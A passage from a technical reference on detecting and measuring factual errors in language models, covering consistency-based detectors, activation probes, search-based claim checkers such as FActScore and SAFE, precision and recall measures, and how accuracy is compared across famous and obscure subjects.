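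Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give a simple score of this kind for a single claim:

consistency = samples that support the claim / all samples

If seven of ten further descriptions of the town also mention that its tannery closed, the claim scores 0.7.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The evaluator samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and calculates

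SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a little-known painter was born. Six answers say 1874, three say 1878 and one says 1869. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Ten identical answers give 0, even if the year is wrong.

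The grouping step matters a great deal when answers contain figures. Two answers usually share a group if each implies the other, so "1874" and "He was born in 1874" belong together. Pawar and colleagues instead turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and group answers whose lists are similar enough. Sentences that differ by one digit can have almost identical lists. If 1874 and 1878 fell into one group, the entropy in the example would drop from 0.90 to 0.33. An evaluator who asks only for a year can avoid this by comparing the years directly.

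A model can also state its confidence, for instance by writing that it is 80% sure. A related method is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. The evaluator shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is right, and looks up the probability of each possible next word. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) calculates the score as

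P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.30, the score is 0.60. Another signal, which takes less compute, is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer when it generated them.

The fourth method trains a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The evaluator runs answers already labelled right or wrong through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer (often at the last word), and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. The classifier then scores new answers from their activations alone. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals, and the labels have to come from questions with an answer key.

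### Results on newer models

The first results for these methods are now mostly of historical interest. SelfCheckGPT (2023) used a test set of 238 articles that GPT-3 wrote about people. Azaria and Mitchell's activation classifiers, from the same year, labeled statements as true or false with 60–80% accuracy.

Most recent tests report the AUC, which measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance). For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, *OpenHalDet* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84 for a version of SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA, but only 0.62 on average across a wider range of tasks that includes mathematics and code. The model's stated confidence scored lower, at 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on average.

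Simple comparisons can work as well as elaborate ones when answers are short. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared several methods with a count of the words that repeated answers share. On closed-book TriviaQA questions, the word count scored 0.84 for Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.69 for semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5 3B, all three scored between 0.86 and 0.89. But Llama answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly and Qwen only five, so the order of the methods is very uncertain. Tests of error detectors on obscure subjects will often have this problem, because the model gives few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

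Gupta and colleagues' method, ConFactCheck, asks the model a separate question about each key fact in its answer. In their example, an answer lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006, but the model gives 2022 for the last one when asked again. In eight comparisons with the best version of SelfCheckGPT, ConFactCheck scored higher in three, lower in four and the same in one, but it needed fewer calls to the model.

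Semantic entropy did badly in a recent test with questions much like the one about the census. Pawar and colleagues used about 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, many of which ask for exact names, dates and amounts. Standard semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.51, almost chance, for both GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5.4. A score based on word probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.72, respectively.

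The grouping step may be part of the problem. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from images of handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50. A variant that measures how similar the answers are, instead of grouping them, scored 0.77 on the same answers, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

### Why does agreement on an exact figure count for more?

Matching answers are good evidence that a model is right only if wrong answers rarely match. Any two wrong replies to a yes-or-no question match because there is only one wrong answer, whereas an invented population could be any of thousands of wrong figures.

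Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of an evaluator's questions and guesses the rest. The evaluator asks each question twice and keeps only the answers that match.

| Question | Right before the check | Right among matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the town have more than 4,000 inhabitants? (even guesses) | 65% | 73% |
| How many inhabitants did it have? (guesses spread evenly from 3,000 to 5,000) | 30% | 99.9% |
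| The same question, if two wrong figures match half the time | 30% | 46% |

For the population question, the share right among matching answers is roughly

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70c)

where c is the chance that two wrong answers match. The value of agreement therefore depends on how widely the model's wrong answers spread, and more options only make a wide spread possible.

Althoubi (2026) measured this chance directly in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Two Qwen3 models of different sizes answered each of 1,171 mathematics and science problems eight times, with and without writing out their reasoning first.

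| Type of question | Chance that two wrong answers match, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 10–38% | 19–59% |
| Multiple choice | 59–65% | 74–77% |

Wrong answers varied more when the model had no fixed options to choose from, but far less than uniform guessing would produce. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, although it also made them less frequent. In mathematics, the same mistake leads to the same wrong result, so invented population figures may well vary more than these answers did. By the same measure, if the painter was born in 1880 and all ten answers above were wrong, two of them picked at random would match 40% of the time.

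A model's repeated answers to a multiple-choice question can also agree because of the order of the options. Althoubi cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. The 48% figure is rough because students on a course ran the tests and did not record the exact model versions.

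A model may give the same exact figure every time because it has learned a wrong one. Asked for a town's population, it may repeat the population of its parish, or a misprint that several websites copied. Such agreement suggests that the model didn't make the figure up, but it doesn't show that the figure is correct.

Long answers can agree because they start from the same mistake. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and builds a biography around the error. Repeated biographies are very similar, so comparing them reveals little sign of the error. When the researchers asked only about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied.

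Fan and colleagues turned this into a test by having models answer short questions about each claim in their own text, then estimate how much the answers contradicted that text. A model whose short answers never contradict its original text scores 1.

| Model | Biographies, often of lesser-known people | Popular topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.91 |

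The models produced more contradictions in the biographies, where they probably had less information. To check the census figure, an evaluator should therefore ask for it on its own rather than ask for ten descriptions of the town.

### What if the model repeats the same falsehood?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and all 15 further samples had the same meaning. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from consistent errors, and from errors that varied between samples. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

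| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Activation classifier trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Activation classifier trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy had the largest drop, as its formula implies. The activation classifiers held up best, especially when trained on the same kind of question. Adding activations from a second model that read the same answer raised the last figure from 0.79 to 0.85.

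Larger models may not make fewer consistent errors. Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes, so repeated sampling detects a smaller share of those mistakes. The sampling used fairly low randomness, and some of the consistent errors might have varied at a higher setting.

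It is not clear whether consistent errors are more common on obscure subjects or on famous ones. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that popularity did not explain which wrong answers to PopQA questions stayed highly consistent, even though widespread misconceptions about famous people seem an obvious source of such errors. The AUC for popularity was 0.41, slightly worse than chance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's wrong answers about an obscure town will vary when the question is repeated.

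### Do several signals work better together?

Pawar and colleagues (September 2026) combined semantic entropy with word probabilities, because each can detect errors that the other misses. When all ten sampled answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero and provides no further information. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers even on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions where answers vary a lot. Their first combined method uses semantic entropy when the answers form several groups and a classifier based on word probabilities when they form only one. The second, called Stacked, uses a single classifier that takes both measures for every question.

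Stacked had the best or joint best AUC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. The differences between the leading methods were usually too small to be conclusive. On the finance and law questions, combining the signals hardly helped. Stacked reached an AUC of 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 for GPT-5.4, while the word-probability score alone reached 0.75 and 0.72. Stacked also needs labelled answers of the same kind as those it will grade, whereas the word-probability score needs them only to set a cutoff.

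Word probabilities also miss some errors. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers that the model repeated with the same meaning looked more certain by this measure than the median right answer. Althoubi found that the signal can reverse. A high answer probability from Qwen3-8B predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

A judge model that sees no reference can add knowledge that the tested model lacks. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives them high probability. Repeated sampling can expose errors that vary, and word probabilities can expose those with low probability. If the model repeats an error with high probability, only a judge that knows better can catch it. Chauhan tested all three kinds of signal on PopQA, and these are the AUCs of the best method of each kind:

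| Model tested | Repeated answers | Word probabilities | Judge without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The scores are somewhat too high because Chauhan chose the best of several methods after seeing the results. No kind of signal was best for all three models. The repeated-answer method and the judge disagreed on about 29% of Llama's wrong answers and 52% of GPT-4o's. An evaluator who flags an answer when either signal looks bad would therefore catch more errors but also flag more right answers.

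All three signals failed on 500 questions that have no known answer. None scored above 0.59 for any model, or above 0.53 for GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan attributes this to the models confidently repeating made-up answers and the judges having the same gap in their knowledge. A question about a population that nobody ever recorded could produce the same result.

### Checking claims without search

Repeated sampling is impossible when a reader finds a figure in an article and doesn't know which model wrote it or what the prompt was. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, published in March 2026, tests whether a model can assess a claim when given only the claim's text. The benchmark covers 18 methods, three small open models and nine datasets.

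Two of the datasets concern less popular knowledge. For the first, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer PopQA questions and turned each answer into a claim, such as "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis". Removing unclear claims left 5,494. For the second, they took user queries from WildHallucinations about subjects not in Wikipedia, had the same model write long answers, and split these into 36,427 usable claims. A larger Llama model labelled the second set by comparing the claims with supplied evidence, so some labels may be wrong.

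INTRA, an activation classifier, is the best method on average among those using the small models. For each layer, it averages the activations over all the words in the claim, giving more weight to words that proved informative in training. A simple classifier then uses each layer's average to estimate whether the claim is true. INTRA combines the estimates from roughly the middle third of the layers, where earlier research had found the most useful signals.

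| Method | PopQA claims | WildHallucinations claims | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA, using Llama 3.1 8B | 0.893 | 0.735 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for a verdict | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.840 |

INTRA's high score on PopQA is less informative than its other long-tail result, on WildHallucinations, because the researchers trained it on other PopQA claims but not on WildHallucinations. On WildHallucinations, it did no better than asking Llama whether the claim was true, while GPT-4.1 did much better. For an evaluator with no labelled claims about obscure towns, asking a stronger model may be more useful than examining the activations of a weaker one.

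Averaged over all three small models, INTRA scored 0.733, and asking for a verdict scored 0.720. INTRA is also faster, taking about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.25 seconds for a verdict.

### Does a detector recognise falsehoods or unfamiliar subjects?

A detector can score well by recognising which topics a model tends to get wrong, even if it can't tell true answers from false ones about equally familiar topics. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about famous places and 500 about obscure ones, and gets 90% of the first group and 10% of the second right. A detector that only recognises whether a place is famous would have an AUC of 0.90 over all 1,000 answers. Within either group, it would give every answer the same score, so its AUC would be 0.50.

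Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found something close to this in two small models. Using 12,293 facts from Wikidata, they divided the models' wrong answers into two kinds. In the first, the model draws on a real association with the subject, such as when it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, where he lived for many years. In the second, the model barely uses the subject, such as when it names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about. The researchers told the two apart by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's prediction changed.

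| Signal, for Llama 3 8B | AUC for errors unconnected with the subject | AUC for errors from a real association |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detected the first kind of error almost as well as the activation classifiers. Page views work as a signal because right answers mostly concerned popular subjects. In the least viewed group, 5% of answers were right, 1% were errors from an association and 94% were errors unconnected with the subject. A detector that recognises unfamiliar subjects would correctly warn users that most answers in that group are wrong, but it could not identify the 5% that are right.

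Tests with invented names also suggest that familiarity and accuracy are separate signals. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and fictitious athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Measures of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the model wrote anything, separated famous names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous names from real but obscure ones about as well. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extends the test to ten levels of popularity and likewise treats the signal as a measure of familiarity rather than truth.

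But when Brzezinka looked only at the famous athletes and tried to separate right answers from wrong ones, the same measures did no better than a simple check of how uncertain the model was about its first word. Semantic entropy, which had been the weaker method for spotting invented names, reached up to 0.87. An activation classifier reached 0.93 for the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models, and 42 athletes are too few for a firm conclusion. The models rarely acted on their internal signals. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined to answer twice and hedged once.

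The most direct evidence on obscure subjects comes from the March 2026 benchmark, which divided the PopQA claims into five groups by popularity and scored the methods on each. INTRA did best in every group, including the rarest, and its lead was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that internal signals can detect errors even about rare subjects, a result that familiarity alone would not explain. Methods that used only word probabilities failed in the rarest group, while asking the model for a verdict did relatively well there.

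This result is limited because INTRA was trained on PopQA claims, though about other subjects and with other question templates. Each group also still contains a range of popularity, so some of the confound may remain. A classifier could also learn which kinds of answer tend to be right, for instance that "politician" is a safer guess at an obscure person's occupation than "astronomer". That would help much less with a census figure, because no population is common enough to be a safe guess.

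An evaluator who plans to use a detector on little-known towns should therefore measure its AUC on such towns alone. This could require checking many answers. If only 5% of the model's answers are right, as in the least viewed group in Cheang and colleagues' study, checking 1,000 towns would yield about 50 right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

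## Can evidence found by search stand in for a reference?

A judge model can't check a census figure it never learned, and the tested model's confidence can't replace the figure, but a web search might find it. If the census office's table is online, an evaluator can grade an answer such as 4,217 almost as if there were an answer key. Searches on obscure subjects often find nothing, and the evaluator then still has to decide how to count the answer.

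Checkers for long answers mostly follow the same steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, a search retrieves passages that might be relevant to each one, and a judge model compares the claim with the passages and labels it. The score is the share of claims labeled "supported".

A reply might say that the town's population was 4,217, that this was lower than a decade earlier, and that the tannery's closure caused the decline. The first step has to rewrite the second claim so that it makes sense alone, for example as "the town had fewer inhabitants in 1890 than in 1880". The search might then find a table with both censuses that contradicts the first claim but supports the second. If no page mentions the tannery, the third claim has no evidence either way, and the reply scores one out of three.

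Min and colleagues set the pattern with FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. For a single answer y,

f(y) = supported atomic claims in y / all atomic claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. In the human version, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of claims, freelancers corrected it, and a second group looked up each claim. Where two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model wrote it. Each biography cost about $4 to check. The researchers then automated the process and scored 6,500 biographies from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 by hand. They report an error of less than 2% for the automatic version, but this is the error in a model's overall score, which can be nearly right even if many labels are wrong.

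The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. The score is also hard to interpret when the source has little detail on the subject, which is the main difficulty with obscure towns.

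In 2024, Wei and colleagues widened the source of evidence with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). *HalluLens* (2025) says the original set-up used GPT-3.5 to process the claims and Google Search to find evidence. A web search can cover recent events and subjects that Wikipedia leaves out, but search results change, so the same answer may get a different score a year later.

For some subjects, the choice between Wikipedia and the web makes little difference. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. In preliminary tests, the number of supported claims in an answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's own count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. The main evaluation used prompts on 38 topics from LongFact, the question set that accompanies SAFE. A high correlation can hide a constant gap, since a checker that always found a fifth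 less support would still correlate perfectly. The gap between Wikipedia and Google would also be much larger for a town with no Wikipedia page. WildHallucinations compares subjects that have Wikipedia pages with subjects that don't, so it could not use Wikipedia alone without risking that every claim about the second group would count as unsupported.

### How should claims without evidence count?

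Suppose a checker splits an answer about the town into ten claims. It finds support for five, a contradiction for one and nothing about the other four. The score depends on how the evaluator counts those four.

| Treatment of the four claims | Calculation | Score | What this assumes about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 5 / 10 | 50% | All are false |
| Leave them out | 5 / 6 | 83% | They are true as often as the other six |
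| Count them as right | 9 / 10 | 90% | All are true |

In general, if S claims have support, N have no evidence and T is the total, the answer's accuracy is

(S + p·N) / T

where p is the share of the N claims that are true. Even if the checker labelled the other six claims perfectly, the accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Better arithmetic can't narrow that range. The evaluator has to learn something about p, for instance by sending someone to the archive to look up a sample of the claims that the search could not settle.

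A value of p taken from the settled claims is probably too high. There are no web pages about events that a model has just made up, so invented details tend to end up among the claims without evidence. But true details from an undigitised register end up there too.

Counting missing evidence as error can create a difference between famous and obscure subjects where none exists. In this invented case, 80% of a model's claims are true for both kinds of subject, and no false claim finds support:

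| Subject | True claims | True claims for which search finds support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Obscure | 80% | 40% | 32% |

This complicates one of FActScore's best-known results, that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most common people to 16% for the rarest. Much of that fall is surely real, since models also do worse on rare subjects when evaluators have an answer key. But rare people probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, so a true detail about them is less likely to appear there. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored half as well on the rarest people as on the most common. By contrast, earlier work on short questions had found that accuracy depended little on rarity when models had access to documents.

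A closer look at PerplexityAI's unsupported claims shows how mixed the category is. Min and colleagues examined 30 of them:

| Reason for the "not supported" label | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| Wikipedia doesn't mention something it probably would if it were true | 7 |
| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
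| Wikipedia is wrong and inconsistent | 1 |

Fewer than half of the rejected claims directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Annotators rejected the others because they found no mention of them, such as the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which is on neither her page nor the film's. Rejecting a claim for this reason is reasonable for a film with a detailed page, but much less so for a town whose page is three sentences long. Annotators typically made mistakes when the information was missing from the person's own page. One rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, although the page about *Românul* lists him among its staff.

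Irrelevant claims also affect the score. They include claims that depend on an earlier false one and claims that have nothing to do with the person. The published shares of each label imply that FActScore counts them against the model. Leaving them out gives noticeably different results:

| Model | FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% |
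| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI gains the most because it often copied search results that were not about the person in question.

A third label can at least separate missing evidence from error. *FactBench* (2024) presents VERIFY, a checker that searches the web and labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. Its developers used it to build a set of 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, in three tiers of difficulty. Proprietary models did better than the others, and the share of supported claims fell from the easy tier to the hard one. A fall like this may mean that a model is making more errors or that it is writing about things fewer pages cover, and the share of undecidable claims helps to distinguish the two. VERIFY uses a single language model both to split answers into claims and to label them, and its developers acknowledge that using several models could reduce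 the effect of one model's biases.

For the town, the most informative report would give all three counts (five supported, one contradicted, four undecided), because any single percentage depends on an unstated assumption about the four undecided ones.

More recent results show how much thin evidence can lower a score. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) had six models write biographies of the same 183 people as in the FActScore study, then checked the claims automatically against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 14.1%. ChatGPT had scored 58.3% three years earlier, when people checked the claims.

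It is more likely that the automatic search retrieved too little than that newer models are four times less accurate on the same people. The retrieved passages yielded an average of 11.4 distinct facts per person, while GPT-4o-mini made about 28 claims. Across all models and question sets, Jafari and colleagues found that "not supported" was the most common label and that direct contradictions were much rarer. Contradictions were most frequent in the biographies, where a model may give one birth year and the evidence another. Reading 13.3% as the share of true claims would badly underestimate the model's accuracy.

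### Finding a source and reading it

Search results usually show a title and a short excerpt. This is often enough to establish that a census volume exists, but the population figures are in tables inside it. A checker that reads only excerpts may find no evidence for a true figure, or accept a false one because the source looks relevant.

In 2026, researchers built a benchmark that tests whether the sources a model cites exist and whether they support its claims. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual statements. The checker searches repeatedly and opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, to see whether the cited material supports what the model wrote.

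The design also avoids two weaknesses of earlier checkers. First, a model can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer claims, so the researchers drew five from each answer where possible. Second, some claims cannot be checked out of context. If a model defines a function in its own program and then uses it, a web search for the function finds nothing, and the checker wrongly records the function as invented. For coding, a judge with web search therefore read whole answers.

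The researchers' hallucination rate differs from the one used elsewhere in this reference. For the first three subjects, it is the share of sampled claims that failed the check, and for coding, it is the share of answers with at least one invented element. A true claim counts as a failure if its citation doesn't support it.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
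|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on coding. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

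On the research questions, the researchers also reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Citation failed | Content lacked support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models nearly always cited real sources, but about half the time GPT-5.2 still gave details that the sources did not support. The researchers suggest that a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its detailed contents usually appear only in the full text. The models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. An evaluator who only checks that a cited page exists would miss most of these failures.

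Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its answers to follow-up questions, probably because the model builds on its own earlier text. Failure rates therefore rose over the conversation on tasks that needed citations, but they fell in coding, perhaps because the requests became narrower.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, the researchers compared made-up subjects with real but little-known ones, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the work was made up and answered wrongly more often when it was real. The researchers hypothesize that a real work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess.

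A search-based checker can fail to distinguish something invented from something obscure. A search for a painting that never existed finds nothing, but so may a search for one that hangs in a village hall. If the checker treats an empty result as evidence of invention, it may wrongly conclude that the real painting was invented too.

### What precision leaves out

The share of supported claims measures precision, and a model can raise it by writing less. A reply that contains only "The town had a tannery" scores 100% if a page confirms it. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit of FActScore. Recall instead measures how much of the information that should be in the answer is there.

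Wei and colleagues' measure, F1@K, combines the two by setting a target of K supported claims:

recall at K = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

*HalluLens* reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the original tests, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5 out of 100 because it made fewer supported claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target (K) of 64 supported claims and 66.4 with a target of 178, a difference due entirely to the change in target.

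A fixed target is particularly unfair to answers about obscure subjects. If only ten facts about the town are on record and a model gives all ten without error, its precision is 100%, but its recall against a target of 64 facts is 16% and its F1@64 is 27%. To score higher, it would have to add claims that the checker accepts by mistake. Jafari and colleagues object that when the target is based on how many claims models typically make, it depends on the models rather than on what there is to know.

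They instead build a list of facts from the retrieved documents and count how many appear in the answer. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). With equal weight on both,

importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts

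Suppose a user asks for a description of the town at the time of the census, and the search finds four facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town had 3,862 inhabitants | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| It belonged to a larger parish | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Its tannery had closed | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The census volume appeared in two parts | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ordinary recall is 50% both for an answer with only the first two facts and for an answer with only the last two. Weighted recall is 75% for the first answer and 25% for the second.

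Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their results support this more clearly for LongForm than for LongFact. On LongForm, a set of instructions derived from web documents, precision ranged from 20% to 33% and recall from 4% to 9%. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall there, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. It made about 60 claims per answer, while GPT-4o-mini made about 38 and reached 42.6% recall with 38.6% precision. Gemini's additional claims brought little extra coverage. Models were better at including the few most important facts than the full list.

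When documents are scarce, precision falls because true claims lack support, but recall can rise because the list of expected facts is shorter. If a search finds only the town's county and the name of its church, an answer with just those two facts has perfect recall. Jafari and colleagues warn that missing, noisy or conflicting evidence can distort the list. An evaluator comparing famous and obscure subjects should therefore report how many facts the search found for each.

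### How many independent sources are there?

Finding the same figure on several pages is strong evidence only if the pages got it independently. If five local history sites copied 4,217 from one misprint, together they are no better evidence than the misprint alone. Under the formula for the effective number of judges on a panel, five votes with perfectly correlated errors likewise count as one. Pages written by a language model could add to the problem by repeating the kind of invention the evaluator is trying to detect.

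In one of the 30 claims that Min and colleagues examined in the FActScore study, the error was in the evidence itself, which came from Wikipedia. A table showed that the film *Kick* had won the producer Sajid Nadiadwala one award for a debut director, while the text credited him with several and cited a news article that did not support this. PerplexityAI had repeated the text. One case in 30 is too few for a reliable error rate, and it comes from a heavily edited encyclopedia, so we can infer little from it about the pages a search would find for a small town.

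An evaluator can guard against copying by tracing a figure to the earliest page that gives it, and then to the record it came from. For the census question, one scan of the printed table is better evidence than any number of sites that repeat the figure without naming their source.

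## How is accuracy compared across well-known and obscure topics?

If a search finds nothing about a town's population, an evaluator can still test the model on other subjects whose facts are on record. Sorting those subjects from famous to obscure shows how quickly accuracy falls and gives a rough idea of how far to trust the model on the town. The comparison can mislead if the questions about obscure subjects differ in other ways from those about famous ones.

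### Measuring popularity

Researchers can't count how many people have heard of a subject, so they use a proxy, most commonly the number of views of its Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to collect but miss attention that goes elsewhere. Graciotti, Piano and colleagues (2025), in *KE-MHISTO*, suggest that Google's page might get fewer views than Mozart's because people interested in Google can visit its own websites. Views can also rise after a model's training data ends, so *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives Greenland as an example, restricts the period over which it counts views.

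English page views can be a poor guide to how well known a topic is among speakers of another language. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between views of English and Chinese Wikipedia pages was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake that is famous in China could therefore count as obscure in a benchmark that uses English views.

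Other researchers count a subject's links or recorded facts in a database. These counts reflect how much contributors have entered, which may have little to do with public interest. Wikidata has 426,449 entries for rivers, but fewer than a tenth have an English Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues assume that many of the entries were bulk imports.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three proxies and finds only weak to moderate correlations:

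| Proxies compared | Correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Links in a fact database and mentions in Wikipedia text | 0.41 |
| Page views and mentions in Wikipedia text | 0.34 |
| Links in a fact database and page views | 0.26 |

ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links in the database but appeared only once in the sampled text. The proxies agreed most closely on the most famous subjects, so the choice between them probably matters more for obscure ones.

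Votes and citations measure interest within a particular community, so they don't always reflect how widely a person's work is known outside it. Li found that models reliably recognised researchers whose work had broad impact, but often didn't recognise researchers with similar citation counts spread over many incremental papers.

These proxies usually measure how well known the subject of a question is, so an obscure fact about a famous person, such as the name of a poet's landlord, is grouped with well-known facts such as the poet's birthplace. Counting the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did, avoids this problem where the training data is public. *LMEnt* (2025) found that such counts tracked accuracy better than the subject's page views did.

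Researchers also use different cutoffs to separate popular subjects from obscure ones. *TailNLG* (2026) treats a subject as obscure if it falls outside the top 20% of entries, which hold 80% of the recorded facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sets its cutoffs at 20 and 50 Wikidata statements. Scores for obscure ("tail") subjects are therefore not directly comparable across these benchmarks.

### Building a graded benchmark

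Databases such as Wikidata store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example a town, its population at the 1890 census, and 3,862. Researchers sample these facts and turn each one into a question, often with a template such as "What was the population of [town] at the 1890 census?" They sort the questions into tiers by the subject's popularity, ask a model the questions, grade its answers against the stored objects and compare accuracy between tiers.

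Many relations make poor questions, so for *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues removed those whose answers change, such as a rocket's latest launch, and those specific to one website, such as a film's average rating. They added details to questions where two titles might be confused, such as a book's year of publication. They also left out films, books and papers too recent to have collected many votes or citations, because new works could be mistaken for obscure ones.

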